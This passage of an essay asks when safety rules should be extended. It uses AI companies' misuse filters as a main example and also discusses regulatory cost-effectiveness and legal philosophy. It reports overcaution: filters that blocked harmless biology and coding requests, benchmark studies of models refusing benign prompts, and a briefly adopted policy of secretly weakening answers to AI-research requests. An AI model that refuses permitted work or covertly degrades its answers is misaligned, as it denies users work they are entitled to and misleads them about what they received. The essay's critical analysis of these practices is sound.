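| Cybersecurity | The model could make serious attacks easier and cheaper | The same kind of reason, applied to a different harm |
| Copying the model's abilities | Somebody could release the copied abilities without safeguards | Mostly new, because the danger lies in what somebody builds later |
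| Frontier AI development | It could speed up AI in general, including at companies with weaker safeguards | New |

Anthropic had some evidence that the risk had grown in biology. In one exercise, it paired six biologists, three of them specialists in plant disease, with experts in using language models and asked the teams to protect rice from an imaginary engineered fungus. With help from Mythos 5, two of the three non-specialist teams beat all three specialist teams, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). Six teams are too few to prove much, but the result suggests that the model can replace some of the rare expertise that somebody designing a new weapon would lack. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the company's threshold for help with novel weapons, but was much less sure of this than it had been with earlier models.

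That is a good reason to widen the filter somewhat, but it doesn't justify blocking most questions about biology and chemistry. Fable 5 did this at first, blocking even harmless questions about symptoms or lab results. Anthropic admitted these safeguards were "overly broad" and said it had accepted this to release the model as soon as it safely could. By the definition used for the other cases, this was scope creep, although the company chose it knowingly and promised to reverse it.

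The cybersecurity filter was closer to a principled extension. Anthropic had held back Mythos Preview because of its cybersecurity risks, and it wanted to sell the model's other abilities without the dangerous ones. The earlier weapons filters made this easier, as in Volokh's street camera example, because the company already knew how to build and run them. Anthropic described the new filters as an extension of its previous work "with extra coverage", but it didn't argue that filtering biology and not hacking would be arbitrary.

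The filter on copying addressed distillation, or training one model on another's answers. In February 2026 Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to have more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026) reports that critics considered the new limits protectionist, since Anthropic had itself trained Claude on copyrighted text scraped from the web. The safety argument is plausible, because a company that copies a model's abilities doesn't have to copy its filters. But Anthropic would want to prevent the copying even if it carried no risk.

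### The hidden limits on AI research

Anthropic's launch announcement described the filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and copying. It left out the limits on AI development, which the company disclosed in the system card, a 319-page safety document. These limits applied to requests about building frontier language models, including requests about designing AI chips or the computer systems that train the largest models.

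These limits originally worked differently from the others. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, quoted the system card's statement that they "will not be visible to the user". Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful, for instance by changing the request or adjusting the model's internal activity. The company estimated this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

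Researchers noticed within hours. Goldman (2026) collected their reactions in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on openly available models, called Anthropic "anti-science". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, called the policy "secret sabotage" and said it strengthened the argument that AI companies had hyped safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, worried about the effect on people who develop AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease.

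Some of the anger was about the secrecy. A researcher who gets a secretly weakened answer instead of a refusal doesn't know to try another model, and may conclude that a good idea doesn't work or publish a bad result. Even people the limits never affected had a reason to trust Fable 5 less, because they couldn't tell whether they were among the 0.03%.

Anthropic said it hid the limits because visible safeguards have to be more robust, which takes time, whereas it could aim hidden ones more narrowly and release them quickly with very few false alarms. Those are real advantages, but each false alarm can do much more damage when the safeguard is hidden.

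Anthropic backed down on 10 June, the day after the launch, telling reporters that it had "made the wrong tradeoff" and apologising. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, quoted its promise that Opus 4.8 would now answer flagged requests and that users would see whenever this happened. A spokesperson warned that users might get more false alarms while the company refined the filters.

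But Anthropic kept the restriction itself. Willison thought dropping it entirely would have been much better. Jeremy Howard, who runs the research group Fast AI, objected that Anthropic was using its best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else. In his view, that lets the frontier advance anyway and worsens the imbalance of power.

In the system card, Anthropic wrote that it was worried about speeding up other developers who build similarly risky systems "without necessarily having commensurate safeguards". It said it was uncertain how severe this risk was, but that the filters were narrow and shouldn't affect the vast majority of AI research. Its terms of service already prohibited customers from using Claude to develop competing models. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Zvi Mowshowitz defended the restriction but called the original secrecy a serious mistake. He thought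 Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help rivals build frontier models, even if some were competitive.

Mowshowitz is right that a company has no duty to help its competitors, but the evidence that the restriction is a safety rule is mixed. Anthropic calls the limits "competitive use safeguards" in one heading of the system card. If safety were the only motive, a rival with excellent safeguards should be able to apply for an exemption, much as a vaccine researcher can. In its launch announcement, Anthropic offered vetted access for cybersecurity and biology but not for AI development.

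It is also unclear how much the restriction slows anyone down. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told the South China Morning Post that Chinese developers might now find it "nearly impossible" to use Anthropic's latest model to speed up their own work. They can still use other models, including their own, so the effect depends on how much better Fable 5 is than the alternatives. Even if the bioweapons filters work, that is not evidence that the limits on AI development do, so those limits need their own justification. So far Anthropic has given a plausible worry but no estimate of how much good the limits do.

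### Why filters catch harmless requests

Many requests are dual-use, meaning useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. To make a live vaccine, scientists have to grow the pathogen the vaccine protects against. To develop captopril, a blood pressure drug, scientists isolated components of snake venom that make blood pressure drop sharply. A filter that checks only the text of a request often can't determine who is asking or why. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) adds that sophisticated attackers can make dangerous work look like ordinary research.

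Anthropic also flags some requests that it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a safety margin, and made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In July 2026 Anthropic described four categories of cybersecurity request and how it meant the filter to treat them:

| Category | Example | What Fable 5's filter was meant to do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware | Block |
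| High-risk dual-use | Breaking into a client's network to test its security | Block until Anthropic can limit access to people it trusts |
| Low-risk dual-use | Finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many requests but still block a large fraction |
| Benign | Fixing a known flaw, or studying for a security certificate | Allow, with some mistakes |

The cybersecurity filter became stricter still because of government pressure, not because of a comparison with another rule. On 12 June, three days after the launch, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend both models. Before Fable 5 returned on 1 July, the company trained a new filter in cooperation with officials. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that the new filter flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

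Even a filter that makes few mistakes can produce mostly false alarms, because harmful requests are so rare. Suppose that 1 request in 100,000 is harmful, and that a filter catches 99% of the harmful ones and flags 0.5% of the harmless ones. Out of 10 million requests:

- 100 are harmful, and the filter catches 99 of them.
- 9,999,900 are harmless, and the filter flags about 50,000 of them.

That is about 500 false alarms for every true one. Catching the last harmful request would hardly change the ratio, but cutting the false alarm rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would reduce it to about 50 to 1.

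A misuse filter may be worthwhile even if it raises 500 false alarms for every harmful request it catches. If each false alarm costs a user $1, because a slightly weaker model answers, the filter is justified when catching one harmful request prevents more than $500 of expected harm. For a user who wants to start a pandemic that would do $1 trillion of damage, a 1 in 2 billion chance of success is enough to justify the filter. For a cyberattack that would do $10 million of damage, the chance has to be at least 1 in 20,000.

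So a developer can reasonably put up with many more false alarms in biology than in cybersecurity, and shouldn't simply copy the settings of one filter to another. The $1 is also too low for some people. A drug researcher who loses access to the best model for months may lose far more than that, and so may the patients who would have benefited. (The filters weren't the only cost of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic also began keeping business customers' data from models this capable for 30 days to help it detect misuse.)

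### What tests of refusals measure

The nuclear filter shows why good test results can be misleading. Anthropic and the nuclear agency tested it on hundreds of artificial prompts. It caught 94.8% of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the harmless ones, and was right 96.2% of the time overall. All of its errors were therefore harmful prompts it missed. Because these made up 5.2% of the harmful prompts and 3.8% of all prompts, roughly 73% of the test prompts must have been harmful.

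The proportion of harmless prompts is very different in real conversations. If the test contained 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, and a filter that flags 1% or 2% of harmless requests could easily flag none of those 80 by chance. When Anthropic tried the filter on real users, it flagged some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. A second system, which summarised several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The filter also flagged the company's own testers, who didn't know it was running, so it worked to some extent.

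Other researchers have studied refusals by the models themselves. Justin Cui and colleagues built a test called OR-Bench from 80,000 prompts that sound harmful but aren't, and presented results for 32 models in 2025. Models that refused more of the harmful requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too. The same year, Zhehao Zhang and colleagues tested 29 models on a similar set called FalseReject, and found that even the best ones refused many harmless requests. Training on examples of careful answers reduced these refusals without making the models much less safe.

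Recent Claude models rarely refuse harmless requests in tests of this kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports refusal rates for harmless requests on sensitive subjects in seven languages. Fable 5 refused 0.01% of them without the instructions that Anthropic gives it on the company's website, and 0.59% with them. Fable 5.1 refused 0% and 0.34%, respectively.

But Anthropic ran these tests with the extra filters off, so a user who asked Fable 5 about biology in June would have had a much worse experience than the 0.59% figure suggests. The model had become very good at recognising harmless requests, but a separate, cruder system stopped it from answering many of them.

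Filters that covered a narrow list of weapons topics blocked few ordinary requests. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic reported in January 2025 that an early weapons filter increased refusals in ordinary use by 0.38 percentage points. A year later, another Anthropic team reported a new design that refused 0.05% of ordinary requests. False alarms increased when the company expanded the filters to cover nearly all of biology, which suggests that the rule's breadth mattered more than the quality of the technology.

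### Narrower filters and vetted users

Anthropic began to relax Fable 5's biology filter within two months. On 7 August 2026 it announced an update that reduced biology-related fallbacks (cases where the older model answers instead) by about 85% in testing. For the update, Anthropic rewrote the filter's rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, asked experts for comments and retrained the filter. Users could now get help with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and doctors could get more help with clinical work.

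The reduction is large, but it doesn't extend to the people the filter hindered most. Fable 5 still sent questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, so Anthropic conceded that professional biologists and drug developers couldn't yet rely on it. A newer model, Claude Opus 5, was now answering the blocked questions better than the previous fallback, so each false alarm does less harm even if the filter makes just as many.

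Anthropic argued that a broad filter had been better than delaying Fable 5 for weeks or months. This is clearly true for programmers and lawyers, who got a better model sooner. Biologists lost less than it might seem, because they wouldn't have had Fable 5 during the delay either. The argument would be much weaker if the company had kept the broad filter after it knew how to build a narrower one. Ethics boards did something similar when they kept reviewing oral history interviews for decades.

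Anthropic loosened its cybersecurity rules on 1 September, when it released Fable 5.1. Anyone could now use the model to find flaws in source code, the form of a program that people write and read. The filter still blocked searches for flaws in compiled code, the form that computers run. Anthropic's reason was that defenders usually have the source code of the software they protect, while attackers often have only the compiled version.

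This distinction is sensible because it follows the rule's purpose. It will still inconvenience some honest researchers who study compiled programs, as Anthropic acknowledged. The company also reported that Fable 5.1 interrupted ordinary defensive work, such as fixing known flaws, much less than Fable 5 did but more than Opus 5. Fable 5.1 kept the same biology safeguards.

Anthropic offered trusted access to people whose work remained blocked, relaxing the filters for them after checking who they were. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version, was limited to vetted partners in areas such as cybersecurity and life sciences. The Life Sciences Verification Program covers biologists, and the Cyber Verification Program covers security professionals. In October, Anthropic expanded the cyber program from one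 level of access to three.

Most false alarms occur because the filter has no information about who is asking. Trusted access addresses this by vetting users. A hospital's security team and a criminal may type the same words, but only the security team can easily prove that it works for a hospital. If vetting works, harmful requests are much rarer among approved users, so filtering those users as strictly as everyone else would prevent little harm.

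Vetting, however, is a problem for some legitimate users, who find it harder to prove who they are. Applicants have to describe their security work and confirm that they have suitable protections. Independent researchers and freelancers who hunt for software flaws can apply, but Anthropic gives individuals only the level it calls Defense. A talented student with no employer may therefore get less help than a mediocre consultant at a large firm. Vetting also gives the company considerable power over who can do research with its best models, which was part of what worried critics of the AI development limits.

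Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, keep this arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same model, with strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable so that everyone can use it. Organisations can apply for Mythos through the two verification programmes, which the company says it has recently expanded. So Anthropic has narrowed its filters and widened the exemptions since June, but the filters on its best model still cover far more subjects than Opus 4's did in May 2025.

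### OpenAI and Moonshot

OpenAI followed a similar order, moving from biology to cybersecurity. In July 2025 it added its strongest biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer. It said it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but preferred to be cautious. In February 2026 it took the same precautionary approach to cybersecurity when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for programmers. OpenAI sent some suspicious requests to an older model and started a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber.

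OpenAI had planned for both biological and cybersecurity safeguards, although it looks as if one led to the other. Its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, had listed cybersecurity alongside biological and other mass-casualty weapons since December 2023, long before either set of safeguards existed. The safeguards probably came in the order that the models became good at each subject. OpenAI has also shortened the list, dropping persuasion in April 2025.

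The framework now also lists AI self-improvement, a risk close to Anthropic's worry about AI development. But the main protection it prescribes at the first danger level is tighter security at OpenAI rather than limits on what customers can ask. Two companies can therefore take the same risk seriously without concluding that it calls for the same remedy as bioweapons.

Moonshot, one of the Chinese companies that Anthropic had accused of copying Claude, took a different approach. When it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it said it had removed material about cyberattacks from the model's training data. This probably limits the model's hacking ability without eliminating it, because a model that is very good at programming may still be able to work out some of what is missing.

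Removing training data avoids the false alarms a filter produces, because nothing checks each request. But it probably makes the model worse at security work for everybody, and Moonshot can't restore the missing knowledge even for a hospital that proves its identity. The method has one important advantage for a company like Moonshot, which published the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) in November. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without Moonshot's filters, but their copy will still lack the missing knowledge.

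## When consistency is a good reason to extend a rule

Many people who complain about inconsistent rules think inconsistency is wrong even when it does no harm. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin gave the best-known defence of this view in *Law's Empire* (1986), where he argued that a state should act on one set of principles, a virtue he called integrity. Marmor (2004), in *Should We Value Legislative Integrity?*, quotes his advice that legislators should try to make "the total set of laws morally coherent". On this view, if a government protects some people for a reason that also applies to others, it owes those others the same protection.

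Dworkin's best evidence is how people react to what he called checkerboard laws. Suppose a country is evenly divided over abortion, and its legislators compromise by banning abortion only for women born in odd-numbered years. Each side prefers this to losing completely, because it prevents some of what that side considers injustice. The law also roughly reflects public opinion. Yet most people would reject it. Dworkin thinks this is because the state would have to rely on a principle to justify how it treats some women and reject the same principle to justify how it treats others.

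Westmoreland (1991) objects in *Dworkin and Legal Pragmatism* that ordinary justice already condemns such a law, so we don't need a separate virtue to explain what is wrong with it. Dworkin thought justice might allow the compromise because it reduces the total number of injustices. But by that reasoning, a court could convict an innocent man if this prevented several worse injustices. Someone who believes in individual rights would reject both the compromise and the conviction.

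If Westmoreland is right, an inconsistency between safety rules is only a sign that the state may be treating somebody unjustly, and someone still has to find out whether it is. People who eat candy are wronged if the dye is dangerous and the government has no good reason for leaving them exposed to it, not just because the rules for lipstick are stricter. Dworkin limited his own argument by giving governments more freedom in pursuing general policies, such as subsidies, than in deciding what rights people have, and many safety rules involve both.

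The philosopher Joseph Raz had broader doubts. In *The Relevance of Coherence* (1992), he accepted that coherence has some value, since contradictory rules are hard to understand. But he believed that there are many separate values and that no master principle ranks them all. Legislators who care about several values will sometimes make laws that don't follow from one set of principles. They also disagree with each other, and a sound compromise can be better than anything one side would have written alone. Insisting on coherence could therefore mean giving up a good law for a more coherent one.

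The European Union's delayed menthol ban was this sort of compromise. Concern for new smokers alone would have favoured an immediate ban, but the delay gave some weight to people who already smoked menthol. Dworkin could answer, perhaps rightly, that this was a coherent way to balance two principles. But the delay differs from the abortion law in that already smoking menthol is relevant to how a ban affects someone, whereas being born in an odd-numbered year is irrelevant to abortion. So a modest version of Dworkin's claim seems right, namely that a state doesn't owe people identical rules but does owe them a relevant reason for treating them differently.

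### What it costs to save a year of life

American safety measures have been extremely inconsistent in their cost per year of life saved. In *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, Tengs and colleagues (1995) collected estimates for 587 measures that reduce the risk of early death, and divided each one's net cost by the years of life it would save. The median was $42,000 per year of life overall, $19,000 for medical measures, $48,000 for injury prevention and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances.

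In a 1997 report for the NCPA, a free-market think tank, Tengs estimated that screening and treating black newborns for sickle cell disease cost $236 per year of life saved, while controlling radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants cost $5.4 million. Yet the plants had fully adopted the controls, while a fifth of the babies went unscreened. Tengs calculated that moving $45,000 a year from the emission controls to screening and treating the babies would gain 192 years of life, with a negligible effect on the plants' workers.

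She and John Graham, who ran the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, also estimated what would happen if the whole country moved money in this way. The 185 measures for which they had national data cost about $21.4 billion a year and saved about 592,000 years of life. The same money could have saved about 1.23 million years if spent on the most cost-effective measures. That is roughly 60,000 more lives a year, and Graham called their loss "statistical murder".

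These studies are good evidence that protection is inconsistent, but they don't support extending rules for the sake of consistency. For example, requiring seat belts on school buses as well as in cars would make the rules more alike but the country's spending on safety less consistent. Fatal school bus accidents are rare, and Tengs estimated that belts on buses would cost $2.8 million per year of life saved, nearly 60 times the median for injury prevention.

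The estimate of 60,000 lives also has serious problems. Heinzerling (2002), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Misuse in the Debate over Regulatory Reform*, notes that 90 of the 185 measures were environmental, and that the EPA never implemented 79 of those. Tengs said the study had assumed zero implementation for only 20 measures. The study must therefore have treated at least 59 environmental measures as partly or fully in use although no regulation required them. If nobody was spending money on those measures, the government couldn't save lives by moving that money elsewhere. Tengs replied that experts said companies might have adopted some measures voluntarily, but Heinzerling thinks this is implausible for measures that cost so much.

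Heinzerling also found that the studies listed some measures more than once. Arsenic controls at glass plants appeared at both $2.3 million and $51 million per year of life because two analysts had estimated the same thing. Tengs and Graham acknowledged that the studies left out non-fatal illness and damage to ecosystems. The studies also discounted future benefits by 5% a year, so a year of life saved 42 years from now counted as about an eighth of a year. Discounting makes toxin control look especially poor because cancer often develops decades after exposure.

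Tengs defended discounting by arguing that without it, a government could always do better by investing its money and saving more lives later. Heinzerling answered that nobody can go back later and prevent today's pollution. That is a good reply about pollution, but it doesn't settle how much weight a distant benefit should get.

Graham used the estimate to argue for reforming federal regulation, but over half of the potential gain was in medicine. Reallocating money within the EPA's programmes would have produced less than 2% of the gain. Tengs separately estimated that the money spent on 139 government regulations could have saved 211,000 years of life instead of 94,000. However, the report containing that estimate listed asbestos bans as fully implemented, although a court had overturned them.

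So the figure of 60,000 lives is unreliable, especially as a criticism of regulators. The inconsistency is harder to dismiss. The two estimates for glass plants differ by a factor of 22, whereas the costs of sickle cell screening and the phosphorus controls differ by a factor of almost 23,000. Including non-fatal illness and dropping the discount would narrow that gap, but probably wouldn't come close to eliminating it.

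### Sensible judgements that don't fit together

Inconsistencies this large can last because hardly anyone compares newborn screening with phosphorus plants. In *Predictably Incoherent Judgments*, Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues (2001) tested what happens when people do compare different kinds of harm. They recruited 1,035 jury-eligible people in Travis County, Texas. Each person read about a lawsuit and judged how severely to punish the company, then read about a second lawsuit, compared it with the first, and judged that one too.

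One lawsuit in each pair involved a physical injury and the other a financial loss. In one pair, the injury lawsuit was against a drug company that had put a "childproof" label on a cap that didn't meet federal standards. A five-year-old had swallowed the pills, which permanently damaged her respiratory system. The financial one was against a carmaker that had sold a leasing company 1,000 repainted luxury cars without mentioning the new paint. In the researchers' scenarios, every defendant had annual profits of about $150 million and already owed $500,000 in compensation, so these amounts couldn't explain the different punishments.

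Averaged over the three injury cases, the median punishment was $1 million when people judged an injury case by itself and $2.25 million when they judged it after a financial case. The awards in the financial cases didn't change significantly. Participants who used a rating scale instead of dollars showed the same pattern.

The researchers found a similar effect for good causes. People offered more money to address problems such as skin cancer among farm workers if they had just considered an environmental problem such as threats to dolphins.

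People judge a case against others of the same kind. They call an eagle large and a cabin small because they compare the eagle with birds and the cabin with buildings. This is harmless for adjectives, since nobody concludes that the eagle is bigger than the cabin. But a dollar is supposed to have the same value in every lawsuit. If jurors compare each fraud only with other frauds, they may punish a bad fraud more severely than a much more serious injury.

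Sunstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in federal fines, which mostly made sense within each agency but not across agencies. The maximum fine was $7,000 for a serious workplace safety violation and $25,000 for illegally importing a wild bird. The contrast is a little less stark given that their list also includes a maximum fine of $70,000 for repeated workplace violations, and they hadn't checked how often agencies imposed the maximum. Still, nobody seems to have asked whether the fines were consistent across agencies.

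Consistency pressure seems strongest where people already see two things as the same kind of thing. Federal law once required 100 times as much powder cocaine as crack to trigger the same mandatory sentence, and many people thought this was unfair because both are cocaine. Lipstick and candy also had something in common, because both contained the same dye. But workplace hazards and wild birds don't naturally prompt a campaign for consistency, so the complaints that reach regulators are a poor guide to where the worst inconsistencies are.

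Comparison can correct a judgement by reminding people of something relevant they had overlooked, such as that damage to a child's lungs is worse than damage to a leasing business. It can also distort a judgement, because whoever chooses the comparison can influence the result. As the researchers point out, the deaths of buffaloes seem less important when compared with human deaths and more important when compared with injured plants. Similarly, AI seems alarmingly unregulated when compared with sandwiches, but not unusually so when compared with computers.

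Sunstein and colleagues therefore preferred to have judges or an official commission compare many categories at once and correct the worst anomalies, rather than have lawyers show jurors a few selected cases. Their experiment establishes that people's answers depended on what they had just read, not that $2.25 million was the right punishment. They also warned that "coherence is not a trumping value", because penalties could be perfectly consistent with one another and still all be three times too high.

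### When a greater risk is a worse candidate for the rule

Dollar figures make the a fortiori argument's hidden premise easier to test. In this invented example, a regulator already has a rule for Risk A and is considering the same rule for Risk B, which kills three times as many people:

| | Risk A | Risk B |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths a year without the rule | 10 | 30 |
| Share of deaths the rule prevents | 80% | 5% |
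| Deaths averted a year | 8 | 1.5 |
| Cost of the rule a year | $20 million | $300 million |
| Cost per death averted | $2.5 million | $200 million |

The rule costs 80 times as much per death averted for Risk B as for Risk A. To decide whether this is too much, the regulator needs to know roughly what preventing a death is worth. In the early 1990s, economists estimated that people trade money for safety at a rate of $3 million to $7 million per life saved, according to the NCPA report, and more recent American figures are above $10 million. At $10 million per death, applying the rule to Risk A costs $20 million and provides $80 million of benefits, while applying it to Risk B costs $300 million and provides only $15 million. Even if the rule prevented all 30 deaths from Risk B, it would only break even.

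The regulator should still consider other ways to reduce Risk B. A different rule might prevent 20% of the deaths, or six a year, for $30 million. That is $5 million per death averted, which is worthwhile by the same $10 million benchmark. The people exposed to Risk B have a legitimate complaint if the regulator refuses to consider such a rule while spending similar amounts to protect people from Risk A.

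So consistency is useful even if every extension of a rule has to be justified by its own costs and benefits. It gives regulators a reason to look at a neglected risk, and it requires them to give a death from that risk the same weight as a death from any other, unless they have a relevant reason not to. But it doesn't require them to apply the same rule to both risks.

### Six tests for an extension

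Someone who wants to extend a safety rule should be able to answer these questions:

1. Does the first rule's justification reach the new case?
2. Is the risk comparable, according to the evidence?
3. Does the remedy work there?
4. Are the costs acceptable?
5. Was the first rule right?
6. Can the government or company reverse the extension?

The first four questions come from the definition of a principled extension and from the calculation above. The fifth is necessary because copying a bad rule also copies its mistakes, and the sixth because the other answers may be wrong. Clearly failing the question about the remedy or the drawbacks is normally enough reason to reject the extension, but the new case may still need a different rule.

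One objection to asking about a rule's justification is that people can describe it as broadly or narrowly as they like. Meta's original reason for removing manipulated videos was that they could mislead people, which would also have covered a lot of satire. The best protection is to test the reason on other cases. It is too broad if it would justify rules that hardly anyone wants, and too narrow if it can't explain what the first rule already covers. This test won't always leave exactly one reason, but it eliminates many convenient ones. If the old reason doesn't apply to the new case, supporters can still offer a new one, but they can't cite the first rule's success as evidence for it.

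Evidence about a new technology often arrives only after it has hurt people, but regulators can require evidence of comparable risk without waiting for that harm. They can compare risks without being certain about them, and they can consider harm that hasn't happened yet, as Article 7 of the EU's AI Act requires. They should, however, apply the same standard of evidence in each case. A regulator that adopted the first rule as a precaution shouldn't demand proof that people have been hurt before extending it, and campaigners shouldn't rely on a few anecdotes to extend a rule that was based on careful trials.

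Counting deaths can also miss relevant differences between risks. Sunstein and colleagues describe Heinzerling's argument that two risks of the same size may deserve different treatment if people can't avoid or control one of them. That seems right, since a factory worker who unknowingly breathes in a toxin has a stronger claim to protection than a mountaineer who understands the danger. This is a reason to include such differences when comparing risks, rather than to stop comparing them.

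Regulators can't be certain that a remedy will work in a new setting until someone tries it. They often lacked that certainty about the first rule too, so it would be unfair to demand proof before extending it, and companies could then hold up any extension by asking for another study. Regulators should at least be able to explain how the rule would prevent the harm, and look at places that have already tried it, as American officials could do with Canada's menthol ban. If many people might die because of a delay, a plausible explanation can be enough to start with, provided that somebody then measures the results.

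Heinzerling's criticisms are the best objection to a test based on costs. A company's spending is easier to count than illnesses prevented, and forecasts made before a rule takes effect tend to overstate its costs because companies may find cheaper ways to comply. These are good reasons not to reject an extension because its cost is slightly above the benchmark. A rule that costs $15 million per death averted may well be worth having even if the benchmark is $10 million. But Risk B's rule costs 20 times the benchmark. If its true cost were half the estimate and its benefits were twice the estimate, it would still cost five times the benchmark. That cost would exist even if no one calculated it, and people might lose something more important than money, such as access to a useful drug.

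The test only requires checking the first rule's justification before extending it, not repealing the rule. Regulators might still reasonably worry that this would reopen every old argument, since an industry could use each proposed extension to attack a rule that has worked for decades. But a mistaken rule usually does less damage when it covers one product than when it covers ten, so the check is useful even if the first rule stays in place. Legislators have no excuse for extending a rule they believe is wrong, because they can choose. Judges bound by precedent may have less choice, and the FDA had none over Red No. 3.

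The case against reversible rules is that lobbyists can get them reversed too, and that companies may put off spending on compliance if they expect a rule to expire. James Delaney's worry about weakening a strict rule also applies here, and it is strongest when the evidence for the rule is good. A well-supported extension can therefore be permanent, but one adopted mainly as a precaution should have an expiry date or a clear statement of what evidence would end it.

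Reversibility is especially valuable when waiting for evidence could allow a catastrophe that nobody can undo. A temporary rule then protects people while researchers find out whether the rule is necessary. But an expiry date can't reverse everything, since street cameras and age checks will still be there afterward.
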